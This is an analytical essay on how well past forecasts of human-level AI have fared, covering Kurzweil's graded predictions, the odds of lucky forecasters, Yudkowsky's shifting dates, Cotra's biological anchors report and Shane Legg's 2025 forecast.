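Even a famous forecast may be misattributed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and another researcher said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary. Armstrong and Sotala cite the article in their introduction as an example of the claim that AI is just around the corner. The journalist did make that claim, but it would be a mistake to count it as Minsky's forecast.

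### Grading Kurzweil item by item

Collections of dates for human-level AI include only one or two predictions per person to check, whereas Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains well over a hundred for 2009 alone. Graders have disagreed enormously about how many of those came true.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his own predictions. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (only a few years away), 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

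Armstrong recruited volunteers to check. As Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, report, he divided the same predictions into 172 statements and gave each of nine volunteers a list in random order. One volunteer assessed all 172 and the others did as many as they liked, for a total of 531 assessments:

| Assessment | Number | Share |
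|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

Counting only "true" ratings in this table gives 27%. Adding "weakly true" gives 43%, and leaving out the undecided cases raises that to 48%. All three figures are well below 86%. *Assessing Kurzweil* also reports harsher ratings from a second group of volunteers, who chose which statements to assess. They rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

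The lowest score comes from a strict grader who used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and marked 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. That list includes predictions for 2019 and other years, so part of the difference in scores comes from grading different claims. Most of the difference seems to come from how the graders interpreted the predictions.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 there would be computer displays in eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes, and he marks the prediction true. Some soldiers used such displays, and a few Japanese companies had developed them for consumers. He points out that he never said they would be common.

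John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, objected to this kind of defence in his IEEE Spectrum article *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil had complained that critics read his predictions too narrowly, but Rennie thought Kurzweil himself relied on the predictions' exact wording to defend them. The strict grader marked the eyeglass prediction false because pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so if a few specialised users were enough, Kurzweil had predicted something that already existed.

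Armstrong's instructions to his volunteers could support marking the statement either true or false. He told them to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. A reader who expected to see these glasses in shops and on the street would have been disappointed. But he also told the volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions, so one of them could reasonably mark the statement true because such displays existed.

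| Grader | What the eyeglass prediction requires | Verdict | Score for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Some such displays exist | True | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | What a reader in 1999 would have expected, even if trivial | Could go either way | 43% true or weakly true |
| Strict grader | Use beyond the special cases that existed in 1999 | False | 7% |

All three graders could agree on every fact about eyeglasses in 2009 and still give different marks. The strict grader's approach seems best for judging whether Kurzweil foresaw a change, which is what most readers want to know. But it is too harsh as a general rule, because predicting that something will stay the same can also be useful.

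The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The statement scores 50% if it counts as two predictions, but is wrong if it counts as one. Kurzweil himself first counted 108 predictions in the book, and later 147. One commenter on the results said that a forecaster could make a thousand predictions about computer speed, and nearly all of them would succeed or fail together.

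Kurzweil's longer-range predictions were less accurate. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong split the book's predictions for that year into 105 statements and again asked volunteers to assess them. They judged more than half to be strongly wrong, whereas the 2009 predictions had divided roughly evenly between right and wrong. The 2019 results are more relevant to forecasts of human-level AI, which usually look at least as far ahead.

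They are weak evidence about Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI, however. Another commenter thought that he had mostly overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but that his predictions about software, such as speech recognition and translation, were much better. Several of these had come true only shortly before 2020. If that is right, a single percentage hides his record on software, which matters most for AI. His software predictions for 2009 would also have tended to be early rather than foolish, though being early is still a fault in a dated forecast.

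Kurzweil complained that his critics picked out his few mistakes and ignored the rest. He was right that seven bad examples can't establish a success rate. The same applies to admirers who pick out his correct predictions, and to anyone who picks one good forecaster out of a crowd.

### The chance that somebody lands close

Suppose that 20 people each independently name a year for human-level AI. They know nothing useful, so their dates scatter evenly over the next fifty years. Human-level AI then arrives somewhere in the middle of that period. A forecast counts as a success if it falls in the four-year window from two years before the arrival to two years after.

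- Chance that one forecaster succeeds: 4 / 50 = 8%
- Chance that one forecaster misses: 92%
- Chance that all 20 miss: 0.92^20 = 19%
- Chance that at least one succeeds: 100% − 19% = 81%

A community of 20 ignorant forecasters would therefore probably produce somebody who looked like a prophet. On average it would produce 1.6 of them.

Because twenty-year forecasts are popular, someone is even more likely to succeed by luck. Suppose all 20 people made their forecasts in 2005 and human-level AI arrived in 2026. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34% of forecasts fall 16 to 25 years ahead. If these 20 forecasts followed that pattern and were spread evenly within the window, each forecaster would have about a 14% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds would rise to about 95%.

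Shared reasoning lowers the chance that someone is right. If the 20 people belong to three groups and everyone in a group names the same year, there are only three separate guesses, and the chance of a success falls to 22% (1 − 0.92^3). Muehlhauser's findings suggest that the actual forecasts fall somewhere between this case and full independence. An unknown but surely large number of guesses went unrecorded, and each was another chance for somebody to be right.

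We can also estimate how much a success should raise our opinion of the forecaster. Suppose one of the 20 has real skill and a 50% chance of being right to within two years, while the other 19 have the usual 8%. Each person starts with a 5% chance of being the skilled one. A success is about 6.25 times (50 / 8) as likely from the skilled forecaster, which raises that chance to about 25%, so luck is still about three times as likely an explanation as skill.

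Legg's defenders can rightly reply that he repeated his forecast, so it was not a single remark that somebody dug up years later. By December 2009 he was already calling his post an "annual review of predictions" and linking to the previous year's. He had kept the same date throughout, and he gave his reasons and made smaller predictions that readers could check long before 2025.

Legg deserves some credit for keeping his date fixed. Good moved his central date from 1978 to 1994 between 1962 and 1970, so the event stayed well in the future. Yudkowsky published several dates between 1996 and 2001, which gave him several chances to be right. Legg gave one date and kept it as it approached, so his admirers can't be accused of picking the best of many guesses.

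They may still be choosing the best of many *people*, even if each person repeated the same forecast for years. Repeating a forecast doesn't make it more likely to be right, and in a large enough group, at least one person who kept the same forecast will have picked a year close to the right one.

Legg's smaller predictions are a better test of whether he was skilled or lucky, because a forecaster who was merely lucky about human-level AI would have no special reason to do well on them. His exaflop computer and, if Gato counts, his proto-AGI both arrived within three years of his dates. These results are respectable, though many people could have predicted the exaflop computer by extending the same graph of computer speeds. If a skilled forecaster was twice as likely as a lucky one to do this well, the chance that Legg was skilled rises from 25% to about 40%.

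All of this assumes that Legg's date turns out to be close, which people still dispute. Readers who had chosen him in 2009 for his methods, before anyone knew how his forecasts would turn out, would not need to correct for selection.

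## Which forecasting methods did better

The early forecasters used different methods. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil extended hardware trends to the point where computers would match an estimate of the brain's computing power. Goertzel, and Yudkowsky in 2000 and 2001, planned to build the AI themselves and guessed how long that would take. Legg combined hardware trends with what he had learned from neuroscience, then gave an explicit probability distribution over arrival dates.

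These methods are hard to compare fairly when different people used them, since one forecaster may have had better judgement. Yudkowsky's early dates come closest to a controlled comparison, because he based them first on a hardware estimate and then on a plan for his own project. He explained the change on the Extropians mailing list in January 2001.

### From 2025 to 2008

Jim Fehlinger, a member of the list, had noticed that Yudkowsky's predicted date for the Singularity kept getting earlier. He remembered it as 2035 and then 2025, and now it was 2008. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a software breakthrough or on much better hardware.

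The 2025 date came from hardware. Yudkowsky had estimated that matching a brain takes 10^17 operations a second and that computers would get there in 2025. On 17 January Yudkowsky called that year "ridiculously far beyond" the expected Singularity and gave four reasons for the change:

- He had stopped imagining a seed AI that the whole human race would build together, and had worked out how to build one himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.
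- He had cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.
- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. So, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of ideas about the Singularity.
- He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he would have to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity.

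Yudkowsky's date could move without any new evidence about AI when he switched from asking whether he would need a pension to setting deadlines. He was twenty-one, so he would not have drawn a pension until the 2040s. To rule out needing one, he had to name a late year, by which the Singularity would almost certainly have happened, whereas planning his life called for an early year, by which it could have happened. On a single probability distribution, these might be the years by which the Singularity had a 95% and a 5% chance of arriving, and they could easily be decades apart.

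Yudkowsky lowered the estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain because neurons are slow. They fire at most about 200 times a second, and the brain compensates by using enormous numbers of them at once. A spreadsheet running on a 200-hertz processor would also need massive parallel power, even though its sums are simple. Yudkowsky concluded that a fast chip doing one step after another could do the same work as a brain in far fewer operations.

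This argument could have produced the new date without any plan. If computing power doubles every eighteen months:

- Cutting the requirement by 1,000 saves about 10 doublings, or 15 years, and moves 2025 to 2010.
- Cutting it by 10,000 saves about 13 doublings, or 20 years, and moves 2025 to 2005.

His old date is weak evidence that hardware trends give better forecasts than plans in general. It looks better today because he had started from a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. After he lowered that estimate to between 10^13 and 10^14 operations a second, the range Moravec used, his hardware forecast pointed to about 2008, as did his plan, and both were wrong. A supercomputer passed that range in 2005.

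Developers also went the opposite way from his argument about slow neurons. In a comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg explained why chips were becoming more like brains. Energy use rises with the square of a processor's speed, so a hundred cores at a tenth of the speed use the same energy as one fast core and do ten times the work:

- Energy: 100 × (1/10)² = 1
- Work: 100 × 1/10 = 10

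The graphics chips behind current AI follow this design. Yudkowsky may still be right that an ideal program could exploit fast serial steps, but AI developers have gained far more from running many steps in parallel.

Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked where Yudkowsky had written up his design, where the development, funding and staffing plans were, and whether anyone had reviewed his theory about neurons. The next day Yudkowsky replied that he had only said he *thought* he knew how to build the AI, and that the rest took time. He said that if she liked the theory, she could send it to a journal herself. He considered it his responsibility to pick the best argument he had and make his best guess from it, whether or not it had been peer-reviewed.

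That is a reasonable defence of guessing, but it does little to justify choosing 2008. In the same message he listed four things that still had to happen before work could start. The Institute needed tax-exempt status, the design had to become detailed enough for engineers to use, and he had to find both the money and engineers willing to take the job. If each had an independent 80% chance of happening on schedule, the chance of even starting to write code on time was 0.8^4, or 41%.

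Atkins's questions were good because people in 2001 could easily see that the project had no engineers, whereas they had no way to check whether a brain needs 10^13 or 10^17 operations a second. Dates based on plans tend to be early because a plan includes only the difficulties the planner has thought of. Goertzel's ten-year forecast was too early as well, although he already had a company when he made it.

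### Why hardware trends worked at all

Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* attacked forecasts based on the brain's computing power, and Carl Shulman defended them in the comments. He argued that the computing power used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. If progress depends on both, then computing power, which grew more, probably explains more of it.

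Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commissioned an experiment on chess programs that partly supports Shulman. It compared Fritz, the computer chess champion of 1995, with a modern program. The modern program would have won the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computing power by a factor of far more than 1,000. But software mattered much more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old program could not play that well on any realistic amount of hardware.

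Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, made a similar objection about language, asking whether the chatbot ELIZA would compete with GPT-3 if it ran on a large enough computer. Mark Xu answered that extra computing power improves each method only up to a point, and that new methods keep raising this point. He suggested that researchers find the right algorithm fairly soon after the hardware for it exists. Kosoy still found it suspicious that the relation between computing power and performance would stay smooth across very different algorithms.

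The hardware forecasters assumed that someone would find a method for turning much more computing power into better answers, mostly without knowing what it would be. They could easily have been wrong. Yudkowsky recounts in the dialogue that the winning entry in the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 separate models because nobody had a standard method of this kind. Large neural networks later provided one.

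The pseudonymous writer Gwern read Moravec as giving a reason for the bet, which was that research could properly begin only once computing power was cheap. Many people could then afford to try ideas, and some of the ideas would work. This reasoning favours tracking cheap computers instead of the largest ones, which changes the forecast by about 20 years. Moravec's later figure of 10^14 operations a second gives 2005 for a supercomputer and about 2025 for a home graphics card.

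The same method led Kurzweil to a large error. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a brain needs 2 × 10^16 operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would provide this in 2023. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* lists Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card of that period, at about 5 × 10^13 operations a second per $1,000, about 400 times less than he predicted. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 could still prove right, even though cheap hardware fell far behind his schedule.

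### The argument over brain estimates

By 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, including his own youthful use of it. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three quantities:

- the computing power available, which rises steadily and is easy to graph
- people's knowledge of how to build AI, which also rises but which nobody knows how to measure
- the computing power needed at each level of knowledge, which is almost completely unknown

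AI arrives when the available computing power exceeds the amount needed. This requirement falls as knowledge grows, but nobody can say when AI will arrive without knowing how quickly the requirement falls. The brain gives a figure for how much computing power evolution needed, but there is no particular reason for human engineers to need the same amount.

He also pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would forecast human-level AI for the year in which computers first used 20 watts. In his view, brains and AIs use computation as differently as they use energy, so basing a forecast on matching the brain's computation is just as pointless.

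This comparison goes too far, because more electricity doesn't by itself make a program smarter, whereas more computing power has repeatedly improved neural networks since 2012. But that record doesn't show how much computing power is enough, which a forecaster needs to know to estimate a date.

Yudkowsky's main historical example has not held up well. His dialogue opens with Moravec predicting human-level AI in 2010, but several commenters said Moravec had made no such prediction. They quoted his 1988 book, which estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, but a $1,000 home machine not until 2030. The section's heading, "Human equivalence in 40 years", implies 2028. He also described robots that would work beside people by about 2038 and reason far better than people do.

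Yudkowsky answered that ten years had passed between Moravec's 1988 book and his 1998 paper, so Moravec might have revised a wrong forecast once it looked less likely. A later revision can't explain a passage in the 1988 book itself. The 2010 date seems to have been for a supercomputer, so Moravec probably doesn't belong among the people whose dates for human-level AI have passed. His forecast of 2028 can't be checked yet, although one reader who went back to the book thought it also referred only to hardware.

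Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, replied three weeks later in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He used such estimates to set a rough latest date, reasoning that once people could afford to build an AI by brute force, someone would probably do so or would already have found a cheaper way. Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, trained in the same way, would level off at about the ability people then imagined GPT-4 would have. Developers have since built models well beyond that, but they also changed the training, so nobody has tested exactly what he described.

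The two men also disagreed about Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's half-joking rule that AI is always thirty years away. Yudkowsky thought it explained why Open Philanthropy's researchers settled on 2050 in their 2020 forecast. Karnofsky found that past forecasts did not follow the rule very closely. He added that, given his own forecast of when AI would arrive, "a few decades" had been a good answer for the last few decades.

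If human-level AI arrives in 2030, everyone who predicted between 1990 and 2010 that it was thirty years away will have been within ten years of the right date, including those who said so out of habit. The accuracy of these forecasts therefore wouldn't show whether they were based on knowledge.

Karnofsky's strongest point is that a forecast should be compared with the alternatives of its time. Moravec's dates look impressive beside the usual assumption in 1988, which was that nothing like the AI of the 2020s would appear for a very long time. Christiano likewise thought that anyone who says a method never works should name one that did better. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could predict when AI would arrive. That may be wise, but a person choosing a career or a research programme in 1990 still had to assume something about the timing.

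### How one parameter moved a date by decades

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which Yudkowsky attacked in 2021, is the most careful attempt to make the hardware method work. Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She replaced the single brain estimate with several "biological anchors", different guesses at how much computation it would take to train such a system. Then she estimated how soon developers would be able to afford each one.

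*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander revisited her report to examine why 2052 now looked so late. He thought that Cotra had been right about most of the difficult things, including that progress would come from larger computers, and that she had come close on both spending and the price of computation.

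Her mistake was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year. Later figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put it at 200%, meaning that the same computation went three times as far each year. That may not sound disastrous, but the error compounds. After ten years, the two assumptions differ by a factor of more than 4,000:

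(3.0 / 1.3)^10 ≈ 4,300

Cotra relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs. In that study, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved about every sixteen months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a narrow test. Alexander explains that she should have adjusted the rate upward instead. By 2019 AlexNet's performance was easy to match and researchers had already found most of the savings, while the most advanced systems still had a lot of room to improve.

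A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. "Effective compute" is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, and the table assumes that it grows at a constant rate:

| Assumption | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow by 10^12 |
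|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 |
| AlexNet study without her adjustment | 1.7 times | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Epoch's algorithmic gain, Cotra's hardware and spending | 3.0 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Epoch's figures throughout | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes nine of the twenty-two years, though Cotra's actual model was more complicated than this calculation. When the researcher John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model, the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

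Fast growth also makes a forecast depend less on the estimate of the brain's computing power. The estimates in Bostrom's paper and postscripts differ by a factor of 200,000. Supercomputers took about twenty-two years to improve that much at their 1997 to 2020 pace, while growth of 10.7 times a year takes about five. The brain estimate therefore mattered a great deal to Moravec's date but matters much less to a forecast made in the 2020s.

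*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that Alexander was too kind to bio anchors. It accepts that rough estimates often work, because if someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this fails if one of the guesses has no connection to reality. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, and more than 90% of that took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. That means including the nematodes did no harm, but it also added nothing except an appearance of thoroughness.

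They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a change of method. Alexander sees no such change since 2020, but *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* cites test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation before it answers. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much computation in training as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter replied that test-time compute had added about two years of progress at almost no cost but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

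Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a more precise claim that doesn't depend on what counts as a new method. He wrote that even a fairly small advance within deep learning would spoil Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. On Epoch's figures, costs fell by a factor of nine every two years. He was right about the weak point in Cotra's calculation, although he did not estimate how fast costs would fall.

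It is too early to say, as *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* does, that he was simply right and Cotra wrong. Transformative AI has not arrived, so both critics compare her date with what well-informed people expect in 2026. Those expectations partly depend on her work, since some recent forecasters kept her framework and replaced the anchors with their own estimates. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, her median will have been seven years late, which would be a very good result for a forecast made twenty-five years ahead.

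### Legg's date and Legg's reasons

Legg used hardware differently in his forecast, because he thought the algorithms were now the main obstacle. His confidence that people would find them came largely from neuroscience. In 2009 he described the brain as a "fairly sensible looking AGI design", with one system that builds up layers of perception and action and another that learns from rewards. Leading researchers had told him they already had a good idea of how the brain's reward learning worked and would understand it within ten years.

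| What Legg expected in 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Computing power would no longer be the obstacle | Partly right: the machines came roughly on time, but companies still compete for more computing power |
| Reward learning would be part of a working design | Right, though developers of language models mostly add it after training on text |
| Findings about the brain would narrow the search for a design | Mostly wrong: engineers found what worked largely by experiment |
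| Generative models would do the job of the cortex | Right about the kind of model, but the most capable ones learned from text, which he did not mention |

Some of Moravec's admirers would score the neuroscience row more generously. They argue that language models are rather brain-like, because their internal workings resemble activity in the brain's language areas and they share human weaknesses such as poor arithmetic. But Legg predicted that hints from neuroscience would help people build the system, and people discovered these resemblances only afterwards.

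Legg may have been wrong about the route to human-level AI and still have had a good reason for his date. His broad argument was that computing power would soon be plentiful, that many people were looking for algorithms, and that one of several approaches would probably work. Language models fit that argument, although they were not the approach he had in mind. When Shulman asked how he could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window, Legg gave a narrower argument, that neuroscience was closing in on the design. If human-level AI arrives on time, the broad argument will explain most of his success, but his high confidence will still look poorly supported because he defended it with the narrow one.

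Legg also helped bring about what he had forecast. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and its game-playing programs drew money and talent into the field. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they worried about leaving advanced AI to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Legg therefore deserves less credit for foresight than an outsider who made the same forecast would.

DeepMind's effect on the field seems to account for only a small part of Legg's success. He chose 2025 about ten years before DeepMind existed, so the date did not come from the company's schedule, whereas Yudkowsky's date of 2008 came partly from his own plan. Suppose human-level AI arrived in 2026 and would have taken until 2028 without DeepMind. The curve fitted to Legg's 2009 forecast gives 2026 a 6.9% chance and 2028 a 6.0% chance, so his score would hardly change. It would change much only if DeepMind had sped up the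 field by a decade or more.

### Method, width or luck

If Legg's forecast does turn out well, he may have had a good method, a distribution wide enough to cover many outcomes, or good luck. One way to test the importance of width is to move his curve and see whether it still looks acceptable. The table keeps the curve's proportions and shifts its even-odds date by ten years in each direction:

| Even-odds date | Probability left after 2026 | Probability given to 2026 |
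|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| End of 2026 (Legg) | 50% | 6.9% |
| End of 2036 | 91% | 2.6% |

The evidence so far supports Legg over people who expected AI much earlier, such as Yudkowsky in 2001, but can't yet separate him from someone who was ten years more cautious. A curve centred on 2016 would have failed badly by now, but one centred on 2036 would still be plausible, and even an arrival in 2026 would fall inside its central 90%. Only an arrival within the next few years would favour Legg over the more cautious forecaster, because he would have concentrated his probability more tightly around the right years.

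Luck is harder to rule out. Anyone using hardware trends had to choose an estimate of the brain's computing power, a type of computer, and how long software would lag behind hardware. Sensible choices led to dates from about 2005 to well past 2030. Legg's smaller predictions make skill more plausible, but luck is still somewhat more likely on the rough calculation that accounts for selecting him from many forecasters.

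By writing down a distribution, he let Shulman see exactly where they disagreed and let later readers work out how surprised to be, whatever the outcome. Yudkowsky gave his reasons in as much detail in his 2001 messages, but he changed his plan, his hardware estimate and the question he was asking all at once, so nobody can tell by how many years each change moved his forecast. Explicit probabilities make a forecast's mistakes much easier to find, though they don't make it accurate, as Cotra's report shows.

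### Shared reliance on Moore's law

Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg all gave dates for advanced AI in the 2020s or 2030s at some point, but their forecasts were not independent because they all relied on the same trend in computer hardware. Its continuation helped all five forecasts, and if computers had stopped improving in 2005, all five would probably have been too early. Bostrom also used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Vinge knew Moravec's work.

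Statisticians have a formula for how much such agreement is worth. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0 means that the forecasters' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they all make the same error. If the correlation is 0.7, which is only a guess, five forecasters are equivalent to 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3, independent ones. A hundred would be equivalent to only 1.4. Someone who reached the 2020s without using Moore's law would therefore add more than a crowd of forecasters who had used it. Tim Tyler tried to forecast without it by relying on machines' scores on tests such as Go, but a computer beat the best human players at the game he trusted most years before machines were broadly capable.

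Failed forecasts can also be double-counted. Yudkowsky reached both his date of 2021 and his revised estimate of about 2008 by projecting when computer speeds would match an estimate for the brain, so counting them as two separate failures of the hardware method would exaggerate the case against it. They also don't count much against Legg, who used the trend in computer speeds mainly to argue that computing power would not be an obstacle.
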